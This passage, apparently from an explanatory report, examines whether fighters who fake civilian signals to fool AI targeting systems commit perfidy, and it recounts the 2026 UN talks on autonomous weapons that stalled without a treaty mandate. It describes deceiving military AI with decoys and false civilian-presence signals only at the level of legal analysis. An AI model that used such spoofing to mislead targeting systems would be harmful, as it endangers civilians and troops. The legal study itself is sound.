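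The wording of the rule supports Price, but its purpose supports the majority, at least for targeting systems. Price himself says the rule exists mainly so that combatants can respect protected people without fearing that an enemy will exploit their restraint. Unlike a pacemaker, a gun that holds fire when it detects civilians spares people. If fighters can lawfully exploit this, the gun's owners have a reason to make it less likely to hold fire.

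The dispute may matter less for most systems now in use, because a person reads the output. The victim of perfidy does not have to be the person who was deceived. In one example from the *Tallinn Manual*, a unit offers by email to surrender and then ambushes the soldiers sent to meet it. This is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email. By the same reasoning, fighters who fake civilian signals to make an officer call off a strike, and then use the opening to kill the officer's troops, could be guilty of perfidy even on Price's view.

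If nobody is killed, injured or captured, the treaty's ban on perfidy does not apply, though the deception may break another rule. Misusing a red cross is unlawful whatever the result. It is less clear how far this rule extends to electronic signs, and the *Tallinn Manual* experts disagreed on whether it covers an email that falsely appears to come from an ICRC address. Decoys and camouflage are lawful ruses as long as they do not feign legal protection. Decoy phones that imitate soldiers would normally be lawful, but decoys that imitate a family around a gun position would be much harder to justify once the gun opened fire.

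### What have states agreed by late 2026?

States have not agreed on any binding rule about deceiving military AI or checking whether its sensors work. The main talks concern lethal autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties.

An expert group under the convention adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its Dutch chair summarised it at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report affirms that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and requires human judgement and control. It also calls for measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will behave in different circumstances. A weapon would seem to fail that requirement if its owners do not know what it does when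 a signal disappears. But the text only lists elements for a possible future instrument, and the chair mentioned no rule on deception.

States also disagree about what the elements mean. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. In another, delegates were still arguing about how predictable and reliable a weapon must be, and Singapore supported a proposal to restore the words "adequately" or "sufficiently". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute.

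The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may matter more for false pictures of civilian presence. It covers weapons and technical components that operate together and can find, select and attack a target without human intervention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari explains that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The looser wording could include any networked sensor or program that can send data to an autonomous weapon. Such components might then need the legal review that parties to Additional Protocol I must give new weapons. On this reading, a phone-counting program could need a review if its output went straight to an autonomous drone. The Gaza model would still fall outside the definition because officers approved the strikes.

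The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened overnight. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the task was only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

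Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law is enough, and the United States favours voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block the result.
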